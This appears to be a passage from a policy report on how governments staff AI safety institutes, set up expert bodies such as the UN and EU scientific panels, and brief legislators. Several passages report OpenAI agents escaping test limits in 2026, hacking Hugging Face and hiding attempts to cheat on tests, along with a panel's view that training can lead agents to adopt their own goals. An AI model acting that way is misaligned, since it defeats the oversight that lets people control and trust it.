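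Britain's AISI made a similar move in the same year, and its case shows that moving closer to the centre of power need not be harmful. The British government announced the transfer publicly, and extra money followed three months later. The American staff got an informal request, and in November their centre still had the same budget and no permanent director. Until the administration appoints one, raises the budget or lets the centre publish again, the critics' interpretation fits the facts better.

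### The EU AI Office

Because the AI Office enforces the law, its staff must be able to defend a technical judgement against a company's lawyers as well as its engineers.

The EU's 2026 recruitment drive gives some idea how many specialists its institutions lack. The European Personnel Selection Office, which runs competitions for EU jobs, was looking for 240 specialists in AI and 254 in cybersecurity, according to *Κομισιόν*, a Greek news report from insider.gr. The jobs are at grade AD 8, where pay starts at €8,911 a month, or about €107,000 a year. That is within AISI's range, so the EU does not obviously pay less than the British. The AI Office is only one of the bodies that could hire the successful candidates.

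The selection method looks less suitable. All applicants take tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning, followed by a multiple-choice test in their field and a test of written communication. This process is fair and protects the EU from patronage, but nobody watches a candidate build an evaluation or break a safeguard, as an AISI interviewer might. Someone who has led such work at a company may also refuse to take an abstract reasoning test. An institution that recruits this way should expect to get capable generalists who know about AI, and it will have to recruit its most specialised staff another way.

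### Permanent staff, secondees, fellows and contractors

Permanent civil servants remember why the government made earlier decisions and still work there when someone challenges those decisions. But they are hard to recruit on government salaries, and their technical knowledge goes out of date quickly if they stop doing research.

Temporary recruits solve that problem for a while. A specialist on a two-year loan arrives with current knowledge and doesn't have to give up a career. In another job advert, Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher*, the institute asked for recruits who could stay for at least 24 months. Two years is long enough to see several generations of models, but a testing body can't rely on temporary staff if they all leave at once, so a sensible institute staggers their departures and puts permanent staff in charge of records and methods.

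Fellowships increase the supply of candidates. A record 74 people took part in GovAI's three-month fellowship in 2025, and alumni of its programmes have gone on to AISI and the US Senate, though also to Google DeepMind. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, had more than 3,700 applicants for its 2026 programme (*From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, 2026). Many people evidently want to work on AI policy, but far fewer of them can evaluate a frontier model, and short fellowships cannot teach that from scratch. Fellows are most useful in offices that already have technical leadership.

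Contractors can supply laboratories and security clearances that an agency would take years to build up. The federation proposes that federally funded research and development centres test models under the June order. These are nonprofit or university-run laboratories, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, that work mainly for the government. Their contracts restrict outside work, so AI developers cannot buy influence over them by hiring them for other projects. The centres would report their results, and the National Security Agency (NSA) would still decide which models the order covers. The federation estimates the cost at $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that.

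The first year of contracted testing would cost at least three times CAISI's annual budget, and officials would still have to understand the results. A government that contracts out all its testing needs at least a few staff who could do the work themselves. Otherwise it depends on the contractor instead of the developer. Contractors work best as additional help for a competent agency, so the most practical order is to hire a core of permanent technical staff first.

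### People from the labs

Former lab employees know how companies train and test models and which awkward results a company might leave out of a report. They may also own shares, have friends at the company or hope to return.

Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs AISI, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined the institute. The sale removed his conflict of interest and let AISI benefit from his knowledge, but he gave up a large gain. According to the *New York Times*, Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to a possible $900 billion by May 2026.

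In Washington the administration removed Burns instead. A director who has just left one developer may be biased, and he will face questions about his impartiality when he tests its rivals. An agency can have somebody else approve decisions about his former employer. If it bars everybody who has worked at a leading lab, it will exclude many of the few people who have trained a frontier model.

It is a more serious problem when someone in a public role currently works for an AI developer. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while planning to remain chair of ARIA, a British public body that funds research, much of it on AI. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She asked the minister whether any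 conflict would be too serious to manage by having Clifford step out of particular decisions.

Conflicts of interest over a tester's next job are harder to control. Somebody on a two-year tour of duty will quite likely work for a lab afterwards, and AISI's red team shares its findings with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the most obvious employers. This could make a tester go easy on them. It could equally make her try harder, because finding a serious flaw could impress future colleagues. Governments can reduce the risk by having two people review each finding and by requiring a waiting period before anyone joins a company whose model they have just assessed. A long waiting period will put off recruits, so a few months is more realistic than a few years.

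### A civilian institute or a security agency

A security agency has secure buildings, far more money, and secret intelligence about who might misuse a model. These are advantages for testing a model's hacking or weapons skills, where publishing the test could help an attacker.

A civilian body can share its findings with the public and other researchers, who can then point out errors. The federation notes that the NSA helps set the classified benchmarks and also judges models against them. Developers cannot see the tests or check that the agency treats every firm alike, and few people could catch its mistakes.

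The need for security clearance also limits whom governments can hire. The highest level of British vetting usually requires at least ten years of recent residence in the UK, and the intermediate levels usually require two. Some technical jobs at AISI do not need such clearance, so it can hire researchers who have just moved to the UK for those jobs.

The UK has combined the civilian and security approaches. AISI is a civilian institute, but Adam Beaumont, its interim director from autumn 2025, came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. AISI shares some research only with certain government agencies and companies, but it published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it. This looks like the better arrangement for most governments, provided the civilian side can publish without asking the security side's permission each time.

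### One central body or staff in every regulator

In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) use the example of policing to argue for central expertise. Police forces used to buy software built for one task, such as matching faces, and its developers could measure the error rate. A force can now simply ask a general-purpose model to summarise witness statements. Nobody has to build or measure anything first, so safety testing becomes optional. Relins and Birks want a national body with the independence and authority to decide when such uses are safe enough.

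Few police forces could afford a team like AISI's, and forty small teams would bid against each other for the same people. One large team can also build tools that others reuse, as AISI did with Inspect, its free software for running evaluations.

But Relins and Birks also note that findings about a general-purpose model in one setting carry over poorly to another. A central laboratory can establish that a model invents facts, but it may not know how much that matters in a custody suite or a hospital, as the regulator for that sector does. Concentration also carries a political risk, because officials in Washington silenced the government's main public source of model assessments with a single instruction.

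A government with little money should build a central technical team first and put one or two technically trained people in each major regulator. They would turn the regulator's problems into tests that the central team can run, and explain the results to colleagues who know the sector.

### Signs that capacity is failing

Turnover is hard to interpret. AISI has also changed its leaders often. Beaumont replaced Oliver Ilott, its founding director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who helped to set up the institute, succeeded Beaumont in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Irving has also left. The institute was testing new models again within two months of de Zoete's appointment, which suggests that enough of the people who do the work had stayed.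 It would be more worrying if several members of one testing team left together, or if a body lost its director and stopped producing anything.

An agency's long-vacant posts are more revealing than its budget, because a government can announce funding in a day. The clearest example is CAISI's lack of a permanent director. An acting head who also runs the parent agency has less time for the job and less authority to argue with the White House.

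In July 2026 a committee of British MPs asked to meet AISI. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that the request went unconfirmed for almost two months. The institute then offered a date when Parliament was not sitting. Ministers had just broken up its department and changed its director, so the delay may reflect disruption rather than evasion. A similar delay in a quieter year would be a poor sign, though, because AISI exists to inform the government.

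The most serious symptom of a staff shortage is that governments rely on what companies say about themselves. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Onwurah asked the minister how confident the government was that developers were testing their models properly before release. A government with enough capable staff can answer that from its own measurements, including the failures it found, instead of asking the developers and passing on their reply.

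## Setting up and using expert bodies

Government scientists can't know every field that AI affects, and a minister can't easily tell when her own staff are wrong. Governments therefore also ask expert bodies, which are permanent or temporary groups of specialists, to inform or advise them.

An expert body can summarise what researchers know, recommend a measure, or warn of a danger. Each job calls for different rules. A summary has to be acceptable to people who disagree about policy, so its writers may need months. A warning is useless if it comes too late. Recommending a measure means taking a side, so it matters more who the members are and who else pays them.

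### Summaries of the science

World leaders at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for what became the International AI Safety Report. It is meant to give governments a shared account of what general-purpose AI can do, what the risks are and how to manage them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the team of more than 30 people who write it. Outside specialists comment on early drafts. A later draft goes to senior researchers, companies, civil society groups, and an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations.

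Companies can comment on the International AI Safety Report but do not control its text. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed the 2026 edition, and Bengio and colleagues decided which suggestions to adopt. The governments' nominees gave only technical feedback.

The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, which lets governments with very different policies take part. China, for example, nominated a member of its expert panel, but the United States, where most of the leading developers are, is not on the published list of nominating countries. The report's stated aim is to help officials with the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting before the evidence is clear and waiting until it may be too late.

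A summary of the evidence does not tell officials what to do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* that skilled attackers given ten attempts could get past models' safeguards about half the time. That could be a reason to delay a release, require better monitoring, or stop relying on safeguards against skilled attackers. Someone in government has to work out which, so a summary is most useful to governments that already have technical staff.

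A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. Bengio's team published two shorter updates in 2025 to fill the gap between editions.

The United Nations has a similar body with a wider remit. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, from every region. Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. The United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the secretary-general, António Guterres, told the panel's first meeting that an earlier UN advisory body on AI had been "policy-oriented" and that the new panel's work was scientific. The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and its first full assessment is due in 2027. Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel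 Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation* lists farming, education, child safety and human rights among its subjects. Bengio's other team, by contrast, narrowed its 2026 edition to risks from the most advanced systems.

The UN panel has shown that a summarising body can also work fairly fast. In September it published a brief on the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face that summer. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some had hidden their attempts to cheat on the tests, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) gives two explanations: OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity, and, more worryingly for the panel, current training methods can lead agents to adopt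 their own goals and hide their actions.

Separating the explanations helps officials because each one calls for different measures. Better security would fix the neglect, but it might not contain agents that understand the barriers and plan around them. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to take its uncertainty as evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

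Members of the UN's AI panel will find it harder to stay independent if governments start to fight over its findings. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke says governments want assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists lose credibility if politicians influence what they write. Oweke once negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries.

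### Committees that recommend

Few standing committees have the job of recommending specific measures on AI. California convened a temporary expert group before it passed its 2025 law. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies makes policy recommendations to the European Commission, most recently on AI in November 2026. Neither has a long enough record of recommendations on AI to show how governments treat such advice.

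The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a new medicine, has a much longer record. Its advisory committees consist mostly of doctors and scientists from outside the agency, usually with a consumer representative and a non-voting industry representative. Members declare their financial interests. If a member has a conflict, the agency can exclude them or grant a waiver, which it publishes. FDA staff write the questions, the company and the staff present their evidence, and the members vote in public, but the agency does not have to follow the vote.

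Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions, 2008–2015*, examined 376 meetings at which FDA advisory committees voted. The FDA went against the committee 22% of the time, and in three quarters of those cases it was stricter than the committee advised. It was more likely to disagree when committee members were divided. The study found no link between members' conflicts of interest and whether the FDA disagreed.

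*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs, 2010–2021* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) found a different pattern. The FDA's actions matched 88% of the committees' votes. It approved 97% of the new drugs that committees had supported, but also about a third of those they had opposed. On these numbers, the FDA departs from its advisers mainly by being more lenient.

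The two results probably differ because the studies counted different things. Zhang and colleagues included medical devices and safety actions as well as drug approvals. Daval and colleagues counted what the agency had done by late 2022, so a drug that it first refused and later approved on better data would count as an approval. We can therefore safely say that the FDA usually follows its committees, but not that it leans in one direction when it disagrees with them.

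High agreement does not prove that the committees change many decisions either, because they see much the same data as the agency's staff and would often reach the same view anyway. Hard cases are more informative. In November 2020 a committee considered aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. The FDA asked whether one favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The agency approved the drug the following June based on its effect on protein deposits in the brain, which it had not asked the committee to judge. Three committee members resigned after the approval.

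The FDA was within its rights. But it asked the committee for a recommendation on one question and then based its decision on another, so the committee's expertise had little bearing on the argument that decided the matter. Anyone could see this because the questions and votes were public.

### The EU panel that can raise an alarm

The EU's AI Act set up a scientific panel to help the AI Office enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The panel advises the office and can send it a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*.

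The European Commission appointed 60 members to its expert panel in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars anyone who works for an AI provider, or has a contract with one that could affect their independence. Members must declare their interests, including relevant facts about close relatives, and the Commission puts the declarations online. It must also publish the panel's opinions unless doing so would reveal business secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests.

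At least four fifths of the members of the EU's scientific panel on AI must come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, and no country may have more than three. Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament writing in a personal capacity, feared in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that these rules would fill the seats with generalists. He wanted younger people who had tested frontier models themselves. He also thought some ties to industry were tolerable if enough members had none, since many of the best researchers have done paid work for AI companies.

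The result is better than he feared. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* names Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and lists several specialists in testing and controlling advanced models. Eleven members come from outside the EU and its three partners, one fewer than the rules allow.

An alert needs a simple majority, which means 31 members if all the seats are filled. The AI Office then has two weeks to use its powers or close the matter, according to *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025), Springlex's copy of the rule. Those powers include demanding documents and testing the model.

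The majority rule protects companies from one member's pet concern, but it could be slow when the evidence is technical and only five or six members fully understand it. The panel also depends on the AI Office for facts. A third of the members can back a request for information from a developer, but the office may refuse it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Members can draft an alert on their own initiative, but the Commission pays them only for work that the AI Office has requested. An expert who suspects a problem therefore has to find the evidence and persuade 30 colleagues, probably without being paid for the work.

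The panel has probably not issued an alert yet, though one could be confidential. The European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, does not list one, and neither does *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the Commission's account of a meeting on 23 November. In October the panel held a special meeting about models escaping human control, then supplied questions for the AI Office to send to OpenAI and Anthropic, including whether the incidents had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. An alert would have added little because the office was already investigating. The panel's power to issue alerts will be properly tested when it is worried about a risk that the office is not already concerned about.

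Governments should be careful about treating the opinions of the three international bodies as independent. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. Three other contributors to the 2026 report, Maksym Andriushchenko, Fredrik Heintz and Charlotte Stix, are also on the EU panel. Overlap is natural in a small field, but it may partly explain why the bodies agree when they do.

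### The Super Intelligence Force

The United States relies mainly on officials. In October 2026 President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office.

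Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* gives their backgrounds. All four have law degrees. Clayton also studied engineering as an undergraduate, Michael was an executive at Uber, and Kupor helped build Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm whose founders fund Leading the Future. None has a background in AI research. The members include the vice president and the defence secretary, and the outside participants include Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and the investor David Sacks.

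The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period ending on 12 February 2027. By then it is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what role the federal government should play, according to Townhall (2026), a conservative news site. It has asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that members did not discuss any new laws or rules at the first meeting.

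Asking scientists first is sensible, and 120 days is enough time to collect what is already known. But the Force seems to have chosen part of its answer in advance. Officials said it would leave managing risks mainly to industry, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. If the science advisers find that companies cannot control their models, the Force will have to reopen that choice or ignore the finding. Sacks also co-chairs the president's science council, so he has a role both in giving the White House scientific advice and in the group that will use it.

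Companies are mainly responsible for raising the alarm. Michael is building a system through which they will report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks to the government. In September the heads of leading AI companies also signed an accord with Trump that he called "morally binding". They promised to hire outside auditors and set up an independent committee to oversee their internal controls. The companies want the committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026), a Czech news report. Companies' reports are essential because they know first when something goes wrong. But companies have reasons to delay bad news, and these arrangements include nothing like the EU panel's right to raise an alarm without a company's help.

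### What Congress lost in 1995

For more than two decades Congress had its own expert body, the Office of Technology Assessment. It was founded in 1972 and overseen by a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties. It published about 750 reports on subjects from nuclear weapons to health care. Its staff set out policy options and the likely effects of each, but left the choice to legislators.

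The Republicans who won both chambers in 1994 had promised to cut Congress's own spending, and they ended the office's funding in 1995. The office had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of roughly $22 million a year, which is more than twice what CAISI gets now, even before adjusting for inflation.

When Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, it lost staff who worked for legislators of both parties and had time to study technical questions properly. The office's 1983 review found little scientific support for using polygraphs, or lie detectors, to screen employees. Five years later, Congress barred most private employers from doing so. Legislators had other reasons for passing the law, but they did not have to rely on the polygraph industry for evidence about whether polygraphs worked.

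Other offices took over some of the Office of Technology Assessment's work. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. The old office's major studies often took more than a year, which would be a bigger weakness today. If Congress brought it back for AI, the office would need to publish short updates, as Bengio's team does. The law that created the office is still in force, so Congress would only have to fund it.

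### When the experts disagree

Choosing good members doesn't help much if experts in the field disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about catastrophic risk. They fell into two broad groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an agent that may become uncontrollable. Even so, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

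Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. The people least worried about AI were also the least familiar with ideas like this. They might worry more if they knew the arguments, or they might not have learned the vocabulary because they already found the subject implausible. A single survey can't establish which came first. The lesson for officials choosing advisers is that a distinguished AI researcher may never have studied AI safety.

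A much larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), shows how uncertain individual researchers are. It covered 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5%. Depending on the question wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Most respondents still thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

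Researchers disagree less about what companies should do. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 51 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 safety practices. Of these specialists, 98% supported risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits, restrictions on how people use models, and red teaming. The sample was small, and the researchers chose people already involved in the subject. Endorsing a practice in a survey also doesn't commit anyone to following it. Still, people who disagree widely about the chance of extinction can agree that somebody should test models for dangerous capabilities, so a government can act without first settling that disagreement.

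### How well specialists forecast AI

Specialists have a poor record of predicting when AI will be able to do something. In the same survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but they put the 50% date for automating every occupation at 2116. Those two dates should be fairly close. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date for every task at 2060.

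In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that compared specialists' forecasts with those of "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, 2023). AI specialists put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters put it at 0.38%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months but barely changed their estimates.

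Some of the shorter-term questions now have answers, including whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) reports that superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. AI systems did it in summer 2025. The specialists were closer, but an official who had planned around either estimate would have been badly surprised.

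Experts can also expect too much. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI and now a senior adviser to Bengio's team, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because machines would outperform them within five years. Hospitals still train and employ them. Change in a whole profession depends on much more than how well a model reads a scan.

Governments should therefore ask specialists for a range and the reasons behind it, and avoid tying a policy to a single date. They should also ask what result in the next six months would change the specialists' minds. Bengio and colleagues used work by the institute and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development to build scenarios for 2030 in which progress stalls, continues or speeds up dramatically. Scenarios are less satisfying than one number, but a minister can check whether a proposed rule would make sense in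 each.

### Whether governments defer too much to technologists

Some critics think governments already listen to technical people too much. Mittelsteadt, himself a computer scientist, pointed out in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy* (2023) that 22 of the 26 members of the National AI Advisory Committee were technologists, computer science academics or Silicon Valley executives.

Mittelsteadt's best example is a task force that Congress set up in 2020 to plan a shared pool of computing power for researchers. Congress required its 12 leaders to be technical experts. They wrote a 104-page report with detailed plans for running the service but only two paragraphs on whether a shortage of computing power was holding researchers back. Mittelsteadt argues that this was a question for economists. His view that the shortage was mostly imaginary is harder to accept, since university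 researchers often depend on companies' computers to study large models.

He is right that engineers have no special authority on jobs, copyright or how much risk the public should accept. But he accepts that the government is short of technical staff, and his term "technologists" covers both scientists and company executives. When Sam Altman tells senators how to regulate AI, the main worry is his financial interest in the answer. Appointing more economists wouldn't remove that interest, but a rule like the EU's would keep him off the panel.

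The Super Intelligence Force also shows how much has changed since 2023, because lawyers and investors now lead the American effort. When a decision depends on how models behave, a government needs people who can judge the evidence and other specialists who can explain what it means for a hospital or an election. The task force went wrong because Congress relied on only one of these kinds of expert for a question that needed both.

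### Rules for a useful body

Whoever writes the question strongly influences the answer. Ministers should tell the experts their aim, which the British government failed to do during the pandemic. But the experts need the right to add a question if the official one misses the point. The aducanumab committee would have benefited from that right. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* describes a workable arrangement, in which the European Group on Ethics can take requests from the Commission or start work on its own initiative.

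Publishing expert advice lets outsiders find mistakes and makes it harder for ministers to claim they are only following the experts. A body that handles secrets, such as ways to misuse a model, can publish its conclusion and withhold the method. Expert bodies should also publish their members' interests. The FDA record gives no evidence that members' conflicts of interest made the agency more likely to disagree with its committees, but it can't show whether those conflicts affected how members voted.

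Members who disagree with the panel should also be able to write a short note saying why and what evidence would change their view. The FDA departed from its committees' advice more often when the votes were close, which suggests that officials learn something from the split, and a consensus text can hide that split. Recording dissent matters especially for AI, where a warning from a few specialists may be correct even if most of the panel thinks it unlikely.

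Requiring ministers to answer advice stops them from quietly shelving it. When the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, sends a recommendation to the transportation secretary, the law gives the secretary 90 days to reply in writing. The secretary can refuse but has to give reasons. The EU gives its AI Office two weeks to handle an alert, but only requires it to make a decision. For a recommendation about a model that is about to go on sale, 90 days would be far too long, and a two-week deadline with published reasons would be more useful.

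An official who dislikes these duties may stop asking for advice. Daval and colleagues found that the FDA held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and only 18 in 2021. A government that wants even unwelcome advice should let the body choose some of its own subjects and give it a budget for that work.

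## Explaining research to legislators and officials

Most legislators deal with AI as one subject among dozens and will never read a full expert report. They have many bills to consider, and legislators in 48 American states introduced 1,346 on AI in part of 2026, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Most legislators depend on emails, short briefings and colleagues' opinions, and the industry often supplies the briefings.

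Social scientists have run experiments to test how well explaining research to policymakers works. They give different information to randomly chosen groups of officials, then compare what the groups believe or do. Only one of the main experiments was about AI, so most of the evidence comes from other subjects, such as tax collection and veterans' benefits.

### Getting legislators to look

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI in late 2021. Some offices received expert information with fact sheets. Others received a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. A control group received only a description of the think tank.

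The researchers counted an office as engaged if somebody clicked on a link, registered for a webinar or attended one. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 50 out of every 1,000 offices engaged with the control email, about 64 would engage with the expert information and 67 with the story. The researchers concluded that stories were as effective as expert information, even on a technical subject.

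A click is weak evidence of what a legislator understood, and weaker evidence of how she will vote. Williams's arrest shows how a matching error can hurt someone, but not how often that happens or whether it matters more than a danger that has no victims yet. Briefers who pick stories for their appeal may steer lawmakers towards the harms that are easiest to picture, so a government that is willing to regulate can end up regulating the wrong danger.

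Schiff and Schiff found that legislatures with more staff and money engaged much more with the emails than those with few resources, which probably needed the help more.

### Whether evidence changes minds

*Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?* (Lee, 2021) found that American state and local policymakers moved their views towards expert evidence whether or not it suited their party. In a national survey, Lee showed them established expert findings on needle exchanges, bans on genetically modified crops and rent control, some of which Republicans were likely to welcome and others Democrats.

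The strength of the evidence also matters. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers showed 232 elected local officials strong or weak evidence about policies such as cash assistance and rent control. Strong evidence, from several studies with large samples, raised support by about one point on a seven-point scale. Weak evidence, from one small study or an anecdote, barely changed it. These officials had agreed to take an online survey, so they may like research more than their colleagues do. The experiment also measured only what they told researchers, which has no political consequences for them.

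*Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) examined how briefings affected a public act, cosponsoring bills. Zelizer worked as an intern for a veterans' caucus, a cross-party group in an unnamed state legislature. He briefed 76 legislators individually, each on four bills chosen at random from a list of 16. They cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he had assigned them for briefing and 8.1% of the others.

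One of the 16 bills contained a serious drafting error, so Zelizer criticized it in his briefings. Legislators he briefed were 17 percentage points less likely to vote for it than those he did not. This estimate is rough because it comes from a single bill, but it suggests that briefings can help legislators see faults as well as make them more willing to support bills. However, the sponsor had corrected the error before the vote, so some legislators were probably reacting to a fault that no longer existed.

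Better information did not bring the legislators closer to agreement, either. The briefings mainly persuaded those whose politics already inclined them to support a bill.

### How far one study should move an official

Suppose an official expects a new safeguard to stop 10 more attacks in every 100, and a study finds that it stops only 2 more. How far she should lower her estimate depends on how sure she was and how precise the study is. The standard method, Bayesian updating, gives a simple formula if both kinds of uncertainty follow a bell curve:

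new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

k = s² ÷ (s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of her belief, which measures how unsure she was. The study's standard error, e, measures how far off its result could be by chance. The weight she should give the study, k, runs from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting its result).

Suppose her standard deviation is 5. If the study's standard error is also 5, k is 25 ÷ 50, or 0.5, so she should move halfway, from 10 to 6. If the standard error is instead 1, k is 25 ÷ 26, or about 0.96, so she should move almost all the way, to about 2.3.

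Someone who ignores uncertainty changes her estimate by the same amount after either study. If she always moves halfway to the study's number, her estimate will be 6 even after the precise study. If the safeguard is worth its cost only when it stops at least 5 more attacks in every 100, she will keep paying for it even though it almost certainly stops fewer. If she always adopts the study's number, she will make the opposite mistake and scrap the safeguard because of the imprecise study.

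Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, measured how far officials depart from this formula. They surveyed 400 people, mostly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops and offices. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were aid agency staff and researchers. The participants estimated how much a programme would raise school enrolment, saw made-up results from two further studies, and then estimated again. Vivalt and Coville varied whether the results were better or worse than each person had expected, and how wide the confidence intervals were (the ranges of values that fit each study's data reasonably well).

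Participants changed their views more after good news than after bad news. They also paid too little attention to the width of the confidence intervals, although the evidence for this was weaker, since only one of three versions of the main test was statistically significant. Vivalt and Coville estimated that after six studies a typical participant would think a programme about 9% more effective than the formula implies, and would be too confident about it. Policymakers started with higher and firmer expectations than researchers, despite knowing less about the programmes, but both groups had about the same biases, so an expert who briefs a minister can have them too.

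The bias towards good news is less certain than the neglect of precision. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar experiment with 764 Brazilian municipal officials, mostly mayors, which found little sign that they favoured good news. The officials gave more weight to larger studies, but the increase was probably smaller than the formula calls for. About a quarter did not change their estimates at all.

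How researchers explain a study affects whether officials remember it. Nakajima (2021), in *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, asked American education officials to predict the effect of charter schools on test scores, gave them new information, and surveyed them again six weeks later. Research had a large and lasting effect only on officials who had also read a short, plain explanation of how the researchers got the result. After six weeks, the average official gave the research a weight of nearly 20%, which would move the official in the safeguard example from 10 to about 8.4. The officials did not prefer randomised experiments to studies that only look for correlations, which are usually much weaker evidence that a policy works.

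### From belief to policy

Hjort and colleagues also tested whether information changes what governments do. They invited 881 randomly chosen mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers, which studies had shown to increase payment. Those who came also got a printed summary. A control group of 937 mayors got no invitation. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of the control group's municipalities were sending such letters, and attending the session had raised the chance by 10 percentage points. Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, so there were roughly four extra adoptions for every 100 invitations.

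That is a good result for 45 minutes. But the letters were cheap and easy to send, and no powerful group stood to lose from them. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that a recommendation without any research behind it might have worked as well.

Even cities that run their own experiments often ignore the results. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed 30 American cities that had tested small changes to their letters and messages in 73 randomised trials. The cities adopted the new version in 27% of cases, and the strength of the evidence did not strongly predict which changes they adopted. They adopted 25% of the changes that had appeared to make things worse, according to the passage quoted in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges* (Collins, 2024).

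The best predictor of whether a city adopted a tested message was whether the trial had altered one the city already sent. Staff could keep the new wording the next time an existing message went out, but somebody had to make a new message part of the city's routine. DellaVigna and colleagues found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send, so they attribute it more to inertia than to money. Experts and practitioners had expected the cities to follow the evidence more closely.

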